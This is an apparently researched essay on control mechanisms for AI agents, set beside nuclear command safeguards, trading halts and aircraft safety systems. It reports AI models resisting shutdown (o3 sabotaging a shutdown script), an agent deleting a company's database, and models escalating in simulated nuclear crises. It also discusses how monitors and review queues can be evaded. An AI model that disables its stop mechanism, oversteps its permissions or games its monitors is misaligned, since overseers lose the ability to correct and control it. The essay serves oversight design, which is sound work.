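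Feaver and Geers favoured giving advance authority mainly for defence. Network staff usually already have the authority to block malicious traffic. Shutting down the attacking computer is riskier because it may belong to an innocent third party, such as a hospital whose server the attacker has taken over. Feaver and Geers would consider such a counterattack only when nothing else could stop a severe attack.

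They argued that although code travels almost instantly, a whole attack usually proceeds at human speed and gives defenders many chances to intervene. That is less reassuring now, because the fastest intruder in CrowdStrike's figures for 2025 needed only 27 seconds to spread. People may still have time to respond to an average intruder, but only an automatic defence could stop one that fast. The case for automatic blocking is therefore stronger than it was in 2017, but the case against automatic counterattacks is no weaker, because a faster intruder is no easier to identify.

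The distinction between defence and attack is also a limited guide to what to authorise in advance. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database in 2026 was trying to fix a login problem, and a defensive system that isolates the wrong hospital computer could harm a patient. A better test is whether people can undo the act. A hold, which pauses or isolates a system and can be lifted later, usually passes this test.

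### AI systems that review other AI systems

An AI reviewer, such as the automatic check in Claude Code, applies decisions made in advance to an agent's actions before a person could look at those actions. The company that uses such a reviewer has to settle three parts of the reviewer's design.

- **Inputs:** the reviewer needs the proposed action, the user's request and the rules. It may also need facts about the system. A reviewer that sees an order to delete a storage volume cannot judge it properly without knowing whether the volume holds test files or the only copy of customers' records.
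- **Thresholds:** the company decides how risky an action must look before the reviewer stops it.
- **Outputs:** the reviewer can allow the action, block it or hold it for a person. The company also has to decide what happens if the reviewer crashes. A fail-safe design blocks every action until the reviewer works again.

In Anthropic's published tests, its check wrongly passed 116 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands (11 per cent) and 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few real cases, the true rate for them could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent, so the two rates may not differ. Real overreach could still be harder to spot than a planted command that is clearly dangerous.

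Even an 11 per cent miss rate creates a large risk over repeated actions. If an agent proposes ten dangerous actions in a year, and the check has an independent 89 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 69 per cent. That risk may be acceptable for a test database with good backups, but not for the system that controls a hospital's oxygen supply.

These tests cannot show how often the check blocks harmless actions, because every action in them deserved to be stopped. A company can measure that rate by running the reviewer on ordinary work and having people examine what it blocks. Even a low rate can disrupt long tasks. Suppose a reviewer wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of harmless actions and a task needs 200 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block is 63 per cent. If the reviewer wrongly blocks only 0.1 per cent,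 the chance is 18 per cent. Staff whose tasks keep stalling will want a looser threshold, which lets through more of the dangerous actions.

Holding doubtful cases for a person can ease this conflict. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the reviewer refers the most doubtful 2 per cent, a person can examine all 20 cases in an hour, spending three minutes on each. That is much better than approving 1,000 requests without reading them. But the person never sees the cases in which the reviewer was confidently wrong, so somebody should also check a random sample of the actions it allowed. A capable AI system or an attacker may also be able to evade the reviewer.

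The power to block is usually safer to give in advance than the power to approve. A reviewer that can only block payments may delay legitimate ones, but it cannot send money to a fraudster. A reviewer that can approve payments can cause that loss, much like an officer who can order a launch. Blocking is no longer safer when inaction is dangerous, for example when a reviewer could block the commands that keep a power grid stable.

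### Do deadlines change what AI models choose?

A company may give an AI system authority because it behaved well in calm tests, and then find that it behaves differently in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games that simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

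Twelve games had an explicit deadline and nine did not. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between the two groups. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. Its typical peak on Payne's scale rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, where 450 marks the first use of nuclear weapons on the battlefield and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. It used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

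In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a broad nuclear campaign near the end. A random accident built into the simulation turned that choice into all-out war, and the same thing happened in another game. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately. Claude's escalation typically peaked at about 850, the level for threatening a strategic nuclear strike, with or without a deadline. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one.

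The results suggest that a deadline can make a cautious model much more aggressive, but they do not prove it. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, and the scenarios also differed in their stakes. Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of deadlines and stakes, but thinks deadlines explain the changes because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. The sample is also small. If deadlines made no difference, there would still be about a 3 per cent chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins came in games with deadlines. The models may also have taken more risks because they were playing a game in which nobody could die.

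The deadlines also limited the number of turns, but a model could reason for as long on its last turn as on its first. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effects of haste. The model's position was closer to that of a president who believes that the missiles must launch now or be lost. The results suggest that a last chance to avoid defeat can change a model's choices even when it has time to consider them.

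No model chose any of the eight options for conceding something to the opponent, even when losing. Payne concludes that testers should test models under different time limits as well as in different scenarios. A company should do the same before giving an AI system authority in advance, and should include cases where the system is about to fail at its task and the right choice is to accept failure.

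### What an advance authorisation has to settle

Anyone who gives authority in advance has to answer five questions. The last column of the table gives possible answers for an AI system that defends a hospital's network.

| Question | Eisenhower's instructions | The hospital's system |
|---|---|---|
| Which acts? | Nuclear use in response to listed kinds of major attack | Isolating up to ten office computers, but no ward equipment |
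| On what evidence? | For retaliation, a confirmed nuclear attack and no contact with the president | Two independent signs of infection |
| For how long? | Until the commander could reach the president or a successor | 30 minutes, unless an engineer renews it |
| How can people revoke it? | The president takes back control once contact returns | An engineer or the senior nurse on duty uses a separate switch |
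| Who answers for it? | The commander who acts and the president who gave the authority | A named manager who approved the rules |

The rules that grant authority in advance need a time limit, as does each use of that authority. Eisenhower's commanders could act on their own only until they reached the president, but their instructions stayed basically the same under two later presidents. The hospital should review its rules whenever it installs a new model or changes the network, because the tests that justified the authority may no longer apply.

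Authority given in advance is hardest to revoke during the emergency that triggers it. Feaver and Geers doubted that a president could easily take back control in a fast-moving nuclear crisis, even after communications returned. The hospital would have the same problem if the order to stop had to travel through the part of the network that the system had just isolated. The stop switch therefore needs a separate line, and staff should practise using the switch while the rest of the network is down.

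Someone also has to find out quickly what happened. A February 1957 draft, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, required commanders to report any use to the president immediately. The hospital's system should likewise alert the manager each time it acts and keep a record that it cannot alter. If it isolates the wrong computers because the rules were too broad, the manager who approved the rules should answer for the harm. If it acts outside the rules, the engineers who gave it the ability to do so have to explain why.

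## Locks, pauses and steps that can be undone

Written rules cannot stop an officer or an AI agent from breaking them. Engineers have therefore built devices that remove the ability to act, delay the action or let people undo it. Nuclear forces, stock exchanges and fighter aircraft have used such devices for years, and their record shows how each one affects positive control, negative control and the time people have to decide.

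### Code locks on warheads

Around 1960, allied pilots in Europe sat on runways in aircraft armed with American nuclear bombs. At a German base, American inspectors found that the only visible American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry planned to shoot the pilot if the aircraft tried to leave without permission, but a weapons scientist on the visit advised shooting the bomb instead.

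In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered code locks, or permissive action links, for all the nuclear weapons that the United States had sent to NATO commands. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes the advice of Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, who listed four possible aims for a lock, each harder to achieve than the one before:

1. stop a single deranged person;
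2. meet the legal and political requirements for American control;
3. prevent American or allied units from using the weapon without authority in a crisis or a battle;
4. make the weapon useless to anyone who seized it.

Wiesner thought the locks then available would probably achieve the first aim and would deter the unauthorised use described in the third. The fourth aim needed a weapon that destroyed itself when somebody tampered with the lock. Some later locks came closer by disabling the weapon after too many wrong codes.

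Wiesner did not expect the locks to make the weapons less reliable, but a weapon would not work if its number never arrived from headquarters. Headquarters could send the number wherever it could send a launch order, so the lock needed no new communication line. In an emergency, commanders could release the number to the American officer guarding the weapon, restoring its earlier readiness. The lock therefore let leaders choose when to give up negative control. Generals who had resisted the locks came to see an advantage in being able to scatter locked weapons early in a crisis, before an enemy could destroy or capture them, without handing over the ability to use them.

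A lock gives no protection if everyone knows the code. Blair (2015) wrote that until 1977 the crews of US Minuteman missiles unlocked them with a code of eight zeros. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Air Force told Congress it had never used such a code. In reply, Blair cited the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 manual has the code switches set to zero in normal conditions, and the launch checklist has no step for entering any other code, while the 1978 checklist does. An official history of Strategic Air Command also describes a 1977 programme that removed the unlocking code from the underground launch centres.

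Blair was a party to the dispute, but these documents strongly support the main point that the crews had everything they needed to launch. After 1977 the code reached them inside the launch order, a message about as long as a tweet. Entering it barely shortened the president's review window, though the lock, like any code lock, reduced positive control somewhat.

### The two-person rule

The Air Force changed the Minuteman lock partly so that crews could sleep on duty. It wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, who would be on duty more often and need to nap. But the two-person rule required two qualified people to watch each other whenever they were near nuclear weapons or the controls. Once the code was no longer in the launch centre, one officer could sleep without leaving the other able to launch. Blair added that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, and that the Air Force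 had ignored it.

The rule greatly reduces the risk of an unauthorized launch if people follow it. Suppose one officer in 1,000 would try to launch without an order. If two officers must act together, and their intentions are independent, the chance that both would try is one in a million. If either can find a way to launch alone, the chance that at least one would try is about one in 500, roughly twice the risk with a single officer.

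Launching a missile required two people to turn keys several metres apart within a few seconds of each other, but crews may have found a way around this. *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025) repeats accounts that officers worked out how to turn both keys alone by fastening a spoon to one key and pulling it with a string. Bellovin, a computer scientist, had only read about this, and the claim that every launch officer discovered the trick independently is hard to believe. The code lock that arrived in 1977 would have defeated the trick, because a lone officer would still have lacked the code.

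South Africa used a slower version of the rule. According to Narang, it kept its six nuclear weapons in pieces, and political, military and scientific representatives all had to take part in assembling them. This arrangement gives strong negative control without advanced technology. It suits a state that expects days of warning, but if a state expects only minutes, assembly would take up all the time it has for review.

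A second approver for an AI agent's large payments is likewise no safeguard if one person knows both passwords.

### Bombers that could turn back

In March 1958 the Air Force chief of staff described the "Fail Safe" procedure to the other service chiefs as a way for bombers to respond to a doubtful warning. Crews took off on warning and turned for home unless they received the word "go" (*Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian). He expected future radars to report false targets and did not want to respond to those with missiles, which nobody could recall. He thought that sending up bombers on a false alarm carried no risk.

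The procedure divides an attack into two steps, and people can cancel only the first. Leaders can order that step on weak evidence and gather more while the bombers fly. In the 1958 essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that firing a missile is a much harder decision than sending a bomber with orders to return. The decision to fire requires much clearer evidence, takes longer, and is less likely to be made at all. This agrees with the threshold rule, because a mistaken take-off does much less harm than a mistaken launch.

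Requiring bombers to turn back unless they received a "go" order weakened positive control somewhat. In Air Force tests, the order reached 95 per cent of the aircraft. If that rate had held in a war, one bomber in 20 would have turned back despite a valid order to attack. The Air Force accepted this because if bombers had instead attacked unless recalled, any radio failure could have led to a nuclear strike.

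### Trading halts and the morning of 24 August 2015

Stock exchanges use pauses much more often than nuclear forces do, so they offer better statistics. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, more than 20,000 trades went through in 20 minutes at prices at least 60 per cent away from those just before. The exchanges cancelled all of these trades after the market closed, which undid the worst of the damage. But the 60 per cent cutoff meant that an investor who had sold at 59 per cent below the earlier price was not covered.

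The exchanges then introduced pauses for individual shares. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), a staff paper for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the version that began in 2013.

1. A computer averages a share's price over the previous five minutes and sets a band around it, often 5 per cent either way for a large company.
2. Nobody can trade outside the band.
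3. If orders push the price against the edge of the band, traders have 15 seconds to bring it back.
4. If they do not, the exchange halts trading in the share for five minutes.
5. An auction sets the price at which trading restarts.

The 15-second wait filters out brief episodes with little disruption, since most of these episodes ended before a halt was needed. The five-minute halt then gives people time to review what is happening, which they would not have while computers kept trading in milliseconds. The results were mixed. Large companies' shares had fewer halts than under the simpler rule that the bands replaced, but other shares had more. Moise and Flaherty found no fall in clearly mistaken trades, although they had to estimate these from the number of cancelled trades.

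The system had a severe test on 24 August 2015, after share prices in Asia fell sharply. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 halts that day. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that investors buy and sell like shares. Trading in one such fund halted 35 seconds after the market opened at 9.30. It resumed at 9.36 and halted again 15 seconds later, then did the same at 9.42 and 9.48, and halted once more at 9.54. In the 29 minutes after the first halt, investors could trade the fund for a total of 77 seconds.

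A restart rule at NYSE Arca, a large exchange, probably contributed. It let a fund priced above $50 reopen only within 1 per cent of its last price. If panic had pushed a fund worth $75 down to $60, it could reopen no higher than $60.60, and the recovery to its real value could set off another halt. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that these limits slowed the recovery and left orders unfilled. The exchange later admitted that the limits were too narrow, according to the Federal Register (2015).

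ICI's *Traders, Start Your Engines* concludes that the halts worked but the reopening failed, because each exchange restarted trading and handled waiting orders in its own way. ICI represents the fund industry, so it had a reason to blame the rules rather than the funds. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the halts to a surge in trading when fewer people than usual were offering to buy and sell. Better restart rules would therefore probably have prevented many of the repeated halts, but not the first ones.

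The biggest safeguard, a 15-minute pause in all share trading, never operated because the S&P 500 index did not fall by the 7 per cent needed to trigger it. The official index fell only 5.2 per cent, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8 per cent, according to an SEC research note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The index used the previous Friday's prices for any share that had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange, and by 9.35 only 38 per cent of the index's companies listed there had opened.

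The delayed openings were a precaution, but they removed information that people needed elsewhere. Traders had trouble valuing a fund when nearly half of the shares it held had no current price. Halting an AI system can cause the same problem. If the hospital's network agent also collects error reports from each ward, halting it deprives engineers of those reports just when they need to find out what went wrong.

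### The ground-collision system in fighter aircraft

A pilot can fly a sound aircraft into the ground after losing consciousness in a tight turn or losing track of which way is up. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began using on its F-16 fighters in 2014, takes over for a few seconds when this is about to happen. The computer constantly works out what path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It acts when:

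time to impact ≤ time the recovery needs + a small safety margin

It then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

The designers required the system first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to prevent collisions. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and they would soon have switched off a system that interrupted them. The system avoids this by triggering so late that a pilot who was going to pull up would almost always have done so already. The pilot keeps nearly the whole review window, because the system acts only when it would be too late for the pilot to act. A pilot who disagrees can still override it.

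By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. In a recorded case from 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn and the jet pulled itself out of a steep dive. These cases are more convincing than most safety claims because flight data show what the aircraft was doing and how soon it would have hit the ground.

Few AI systems can copy the late trigger, since it needs an accurate map and a well-understood recovery. The invoice agent comes close, because its payments leave at noon and cancelling them takes one minute. Software could safely wait until 11.58 to hold a doubtful batch that nobody had reviewed. An agent that can delete a database with one command may do so without warning, and nobody has a map of everything it might damage.

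### Limits, isolation and rollback for AI agents

The simplest control is a limit on speed. Roughly, the most that an agent can lose before someone stops it is:

greatest loss = loss per action × actions per minute × minutes needed to stop it

Suppose the online shop's assistant grants refunds of $50 and the supervisor needs five minutes to notice a problem and press pause. At 200 refunds a minute, the shop could lose $50,000. A software limit of ten refunds a minute would reduce that possible loss to $2,500. Because each minute of delay would lose the shop much less money, the supervisor is under less pressure to decide on poor evidence. The disadvantage is that after a product recall, thousands of honest customers would have to wait for their refunds.

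| Control | Effect on the agent's legitimate work | Effect on harmful actions | Effect on the review window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed or spending limit | Delays it on busy days | Caps the loss | Makes a longer review affordable |
| Staged permissions | A new agent needs help with large tasks | Keeps early mistakes small | Gives people weeks of results to judge before they allow more |
| Isolation | Stops whatever needs a connection | Prevents spread to other machines | Lengthens it if the danger was spreading |
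| Checkpoint and rollback | Loses work done since the last saved copy | Repairs some damage afterwards | Allows review after the action |
| Emergency stop | Stops all of it | Prevents further actions | Lengthens it unless harm is already under way |

Permission to act can be granted in stages. When American B-1 bombers stood on nuclear alert, crews unlocked the warheads before take-off but could not release them without a second code. An AI agent could likewise be allowed to prepare a payment but need a separate, short-lived permission to send it.

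Rollback depends on saved copies that the agent cannot reach. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database because one command could delete both. Restoring a computer also does not recall an email or make a password secret again after an intruder has read it.

### Do emergency stops work?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A stop fails if the sensors are slow or wrong, if nobody can decide, or if the intervention comes at the wrong time or cannot reach the right place. In August 2015 the market-wide halt failed at the sensing step because the index contained old prices. In the PocketOS case, a person could not have completed the loop in the nine seconds available.

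On early Minuteman missiles, a certain alarm meant that about half the conditions for a launch had been met, according to a 1962 manual that Blair quotes. Crews could then recalibrate the missile, which prevented an accidental launch for about two hours and 40 minutes. If the fault persisted, Blair wrote, crews could only park a truck on the silo lid and hope that it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened. The manual is good evidence for the recalibration, while the use of a truck rests on Blair's account. A temporary hold is still valuable if engineers use the time to repair the fault, but someone has to know when it will expire.

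Unlike a missile, an AI agent may interfere with attempts to stop it. In 2025 Palisade Research gave AI models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer partway through. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

The models had been told to finish the problems, so the result may reflect conflicting instructions rather than a wish to keep running. The test was also artificial and used a model that is now old. Whatever the cause, an agent that can edit its own stop mechanism can disable it. Engineers can instead use a separate system, which the agent has no permission to change, to cancel its passwords, cut its network connection or switch off its machine.

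Even a stop of that kind has to reach every copy. If an agent has copied itself to machines its owner does not control, the owner's switch can no longer stop those copies. A 2025 RAND Corporation paper by Michael Vermeer considered three last resorts against an AI system that had spread around the world: shutting down the internet, damaging electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, and releasing other software to hunt it down. None looked dependable, and the first two would do enormous harm to people who rely on the same networks. Nothing substitutes well for preventing the spread, so isolation is most valuable early, when the evidence of danger is still weak.

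### An agent starts deleting a company's data

The choice of device affects the cost, as this invented example shows. An AI agent manages a company's servers and carries out 2,000 bulk deletions a year. A monitor flags 100 of them as unusual. Of these, 99 are legitimate and one is a mistake that would destroy $500,000 worth of customer records at $1,000 a second. The company could respond in one of these ways.

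- **Immediate stop:** the monitor shuts down the whole agent five seconds after an unusual deletion begins. An engineer spends an hour checking and restarting it, and the loss of the agent's other work costs $2,000.
- **Automatic hold:** the monitor freezes only the deletion, also after five seconds. A person reviews it within 30 minutes, and the delay costs $50.
- **Human approval first:** none of the 2,000 deletions starts until a person has approved it. Each delay costs $50.

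Suppose a person who reviews 100 unusual cases recognises the mistake 90 per cent of the time, and a person who reviews all 2,000, with the unusual ones unmarked, recognises it 50 per cent of the time. The second figure may be too high, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's paid testers refused.

| Design | Yearly cost of interruptions | Expected damage from the mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
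| Immediate stop | $200,000 | $54,500 | $254,500 |
| Automatic hold | $5,000 | $54,500 | $59,500 |
| Human approval first | $100,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 |

The automatic hold leads to by far the smallest losses here. Most of the remaining loss comes from the one case in ten where the reviewer wrongly lets the deletion continue.

The ranking changes in two cases. If one command destroys all the records at once, five seconds is too late, and the total cost rises to $700,000 for the stop and $505,000 for the hold. Human approval still costs $350,000, so it becomes the cheapest of the three. If an intruder has taken over the agent, freezing one deletion leaves the intruder free to do other things for half an hour. If that causes more than $195,000 of extra damage, stopping the whole agent immediately would be cheaper than the hold.

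The company could do better by moving deleted data to a separate store for 30 days, where the agent cannot touch it. The storage would cost $20,000 a year, and restoring the records would cost $5,000. With the automatic hold, the total would fall to $30,000, even if one command deleted everything, as long as somebody noticed the loss within 30 days. A person would then have to approve only the permanent emptying of the store. If the store were emptied once a month, the company would need 12 careful decisions a year instead of 2,000 hurried ones.

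### When the reversible step is the dangerous one

The rule behind this arrangement is to automate the steps that people can reverse and leave the rest to people. The Fail Safe bombers followed it, as did SAC's crews when they started their engines in June 1980. The rule works for most office software, but it has exceptions, including some in the systems where mistakes matter most.

Pausing an AI system can cause harm that lifting the pause does not undo. If the system balances a power grid, for example, a pause could cause a blackout. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control of what they care about without any AI system gaining it, as when an operator stops the AI but loses the grid. An AI system that runs an essential service therefore needs a fallback that keeps the service running during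 a pause, such as simpler automatic controls that operators have practised using.

China's stock market shows that even the prospect of a pause can do harm. In January 2016, China introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent move and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent move. Prices hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then abandoned the rules. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model, supported by market data, to explain this as a "magnet effect", in which prices swing more violently as a halt approaches and so make the halt more likely. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts failed to calm the market and delayed price discovery. The market might have fallen as far without the halts,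 but traders who feared being locked in had a clear reason to sell early.

Staff could react to an AI spending limit in the same way. If the invoice agent freezes for the day once it has paid $100,000, managers may rush their bills through each morning, and the agent will reach the limit sooner.

Attackers can also exploit a pause. In the server example, a false hold costs only $50, but enough of them can overwhelm a reviewer. The reviewer in the earlier queue example could clear 20 cases an hour. If an attacker triggered 20 false holds an hour on top of the real ones, the queue would keep growing, and a real mass deletion would wait in it with the rest. An attacker who knows that the monitor reacts to deletions of 1,000 files could also delete 999 at a time. The company can make this harder by keeping the exact limits secret and by counting deletions over a whole day as well as in each batch.

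The last exception arises when a rival is watching. The Air Force chief of staff was considering only what the crews would do when he saw no risk in sending up bombers that could turn back. On 18 April 1958 the Soviet Union complained to the Security Council about American aircraft flying towards its frontiers with nuclear bombs, according to the United Nations' *Complaint of the representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. Soviet officers could not see the orders that told the crews to turn back. According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, the crews set out without knowing whether the flight was a test. The magazine also wrote that the United States had sometimes sent up bombers so that they would appear on communist radar screens, as during the Suez crisis of 1956.

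President Eisenhower saw the danger that same spring, after the Soviets protested about an American aircraft. His military advisers had pressed for retaliation if Soviet planes seemed to be heading for the United States. An *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian records his fear that the Soviets might think the same way and mistake an overflight for the start of a nuclear war.

Most companies have no such rival, so this exception hardly affects the shop or the hospital. It could matter for an AI system that defends a country's networks. If the system automatically cut foreign connections and moved military traffic to reserve lines, an adversary might think the country was preparing to attack, even though engineers could restore everything in an hour. Governments could reduce that danger by telling each other in advance what such a system would do.

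### Workarounds, and reforms that add time

People have been tempted to get round almost every device in this section. Crews slept in breach of the two-person rule, and the Minuteman code stayed at zero for years. Feaver offered an explanation when he told the Senate that in nuclear command "hardware is trumped by software, and software is trumped by wetware". He used "software" to mean the rules for using the equipment, such as who holds the codes, and "wetware" to mean the people who follow or ignore those rules. Reviews of the command system had found problems with rules and people more often than faulty equipment. A radical hardware solution may therefore achieve little if staff find the resulting job impossible.

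The problem did not end with the Cold War. Blair cites an Air Force list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. They ranged from mechanical failures to breaches of the safety rules, some deliberate. The list does not show how many were serious.

Users of AI agents have much less reason to be patient. Most Claude Code users had at some point turned off approval requests or stopped them for shell commands. If a company responds by forbidding this, its staff may start using an agent it doesn't know about. It would do better to treat each workaround as a sign that a control is too slow or blocks too much legitimate work. The designers of the fighter system took this approach from the start by ranking staying out of the pilot's way above preventing crashes.

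Feaver thought the best reforms would add time for a decision. His examples were missile defences against a small attack, such as one from North Korea, and communications that would bring in every relevant adviser at once. He added that no such reform should leave the weapons unusable in a crisis. A rival may also see missile defences as protection for a first strike and build more missiles in response, a difficulty Feaver did not discuss in this testimony.

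Extra time is usually easier to get with an AI system, because no enemy benefits from most of the delays. When the server company keeps deleted data for 30 days instead of one, it has 29 more days to notice a mistake, and the agent can work as fast as before. The company's staff also have little reason to bypass the delay, because it never makes them wait.

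## What laws and agreements on human control require

Engineers can build time for human review into an AI system, but the main laws and agreements on human control do not specify how much time a person needs. The table compares an American law on AI and nuclear weapons, two understandings between American and Chinese leaders, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and the European Union's rules for civilian AI.

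| Commitment | Action covered | Who must decide or oversee | What that person must know | Minimum time | Check on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 (US, 2024) | Carrying out a nuclear launch order | The president decides and people carry it out | Not stated | None | None stated |
| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | The decision to use nuclear weapons | A human, not further described | Not stated | None | None |
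| Trump–Xi understanding (2026) | Military decisions, or only major ones | A human, not further described | Not stated | None | None |
| Directive 3000.09 (US, 2023) | Use of force by autonomous weapons | Commanders and operators | How the weapon works and what it is doing | None | Testing, and senior review of some weapons |
| Article 14 (EU, 2024) | Use of high-risk civilian AI | People chosen by the organisation using it | The system's limits and how to read its output | None | Assessment before sale, regulators and fines |

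### Commitments on nuclear weapons

The American law is *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, a short part of Congress's defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. The first half is a "sense of Congress", an opinion with no legal force. In it, Congress welcomes AI in early warning and communications, and urges care that AI does not make the country's strategic weapons easier to compromise. In the second half, Congress declares a policy that AI should not weaken three nuclear safeguards: the working of the weapons, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

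Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the law keeps final authorisation under human control. The wording is narrower, because the human actions it protects, such as a crew turning its launch keys, come after the president has decided. The law assumes that the president makes the decision but does not address how. An AI system could supply the whole assessment, and the president could accept it in ten seconds, without affecting any of the three safeguards.

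In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*. Shanahan calls this consensus encouraging but nonbinding. Neither their statement nor Section 1638 settles whether an order given in advance, as in the Soviet Perimeter system, counts as a human decision.

The United States, Britain and France made an earlier, broader pledge in a 2022 United Nations working paper. They promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could cover the assessment step, where a false warning does its damage. But the pledge does not mention AI. Shanahan notes that a draft of the US State Department's declaration on responsible military AI used nearly the same wording, but that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

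Governments have been more willing to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons on its own than to regulate likelier uses of AI. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that they have found this disavowal fairly easy, but have made no formal commitment to renounce such an algorithm. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), Shanahan thinks the greater danger may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe. No current nuclear commitment directly addresses that danger.

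### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI in a television interview, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Bessent gave more than one version of the agreement, saying at one point that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes and at another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

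If the agreement covers any military decision, it applies to each target in a bombing campaign. If it covers only the launch of major operations, one human decision at the start of a war could satisfy it, and software could then pick a thousand targets in a day.

Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That suggests the two sides share the general idea, but it does not confirm either of Bessent's versions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)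 points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

Two months earlier, Shanahan had hoped that the meeting would begin to turn the Biden–Xi principle into concrete measures. Instead, the leaders seem to have extended the principle from nuclear weapons to other military uses without adding any measures.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's rules are more detailed. The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the weapon is doing, and switch its functions on and off.

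The directive does not ban any type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense that it sets requirements instead. The directive does not specify how much judgement is appropriate or how much time an operator should get to exercise it.

It does deal with time in three other ways.

- A weapon must complete its attack within the period and area that the commander intended. Otherwise it must stop or ask the operator for further instructions. This limits how long the weapon can act without new orders.
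- A weapon that works under an operator's supervision must let the operator stop it before it does unacceptable damage. This implies that the operator needs some time, but the directive gives no figure.
- Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt if they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people.

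There is a good reason for the exemption, since a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to fire. But it means that the weapons whose operators have the least time to correct a mistake get less advance review. In 2003, Patriot crews defending against missiles shot down friendly aircraft.

The directive applies to weapon systems, so it mostly doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, the directive could cover a system like Maven, which reportedly recommended the site at Minab.

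The directive's wording may change soon, or may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, which put the deadline in early September. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026), the memorandum also orders the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster and calls for the new directive to make AI respect the chain of command. That requirement alone would not ensure that commanders have enough time to decide, because an AI system could meet it and still give a commander only ten seconds to answer.

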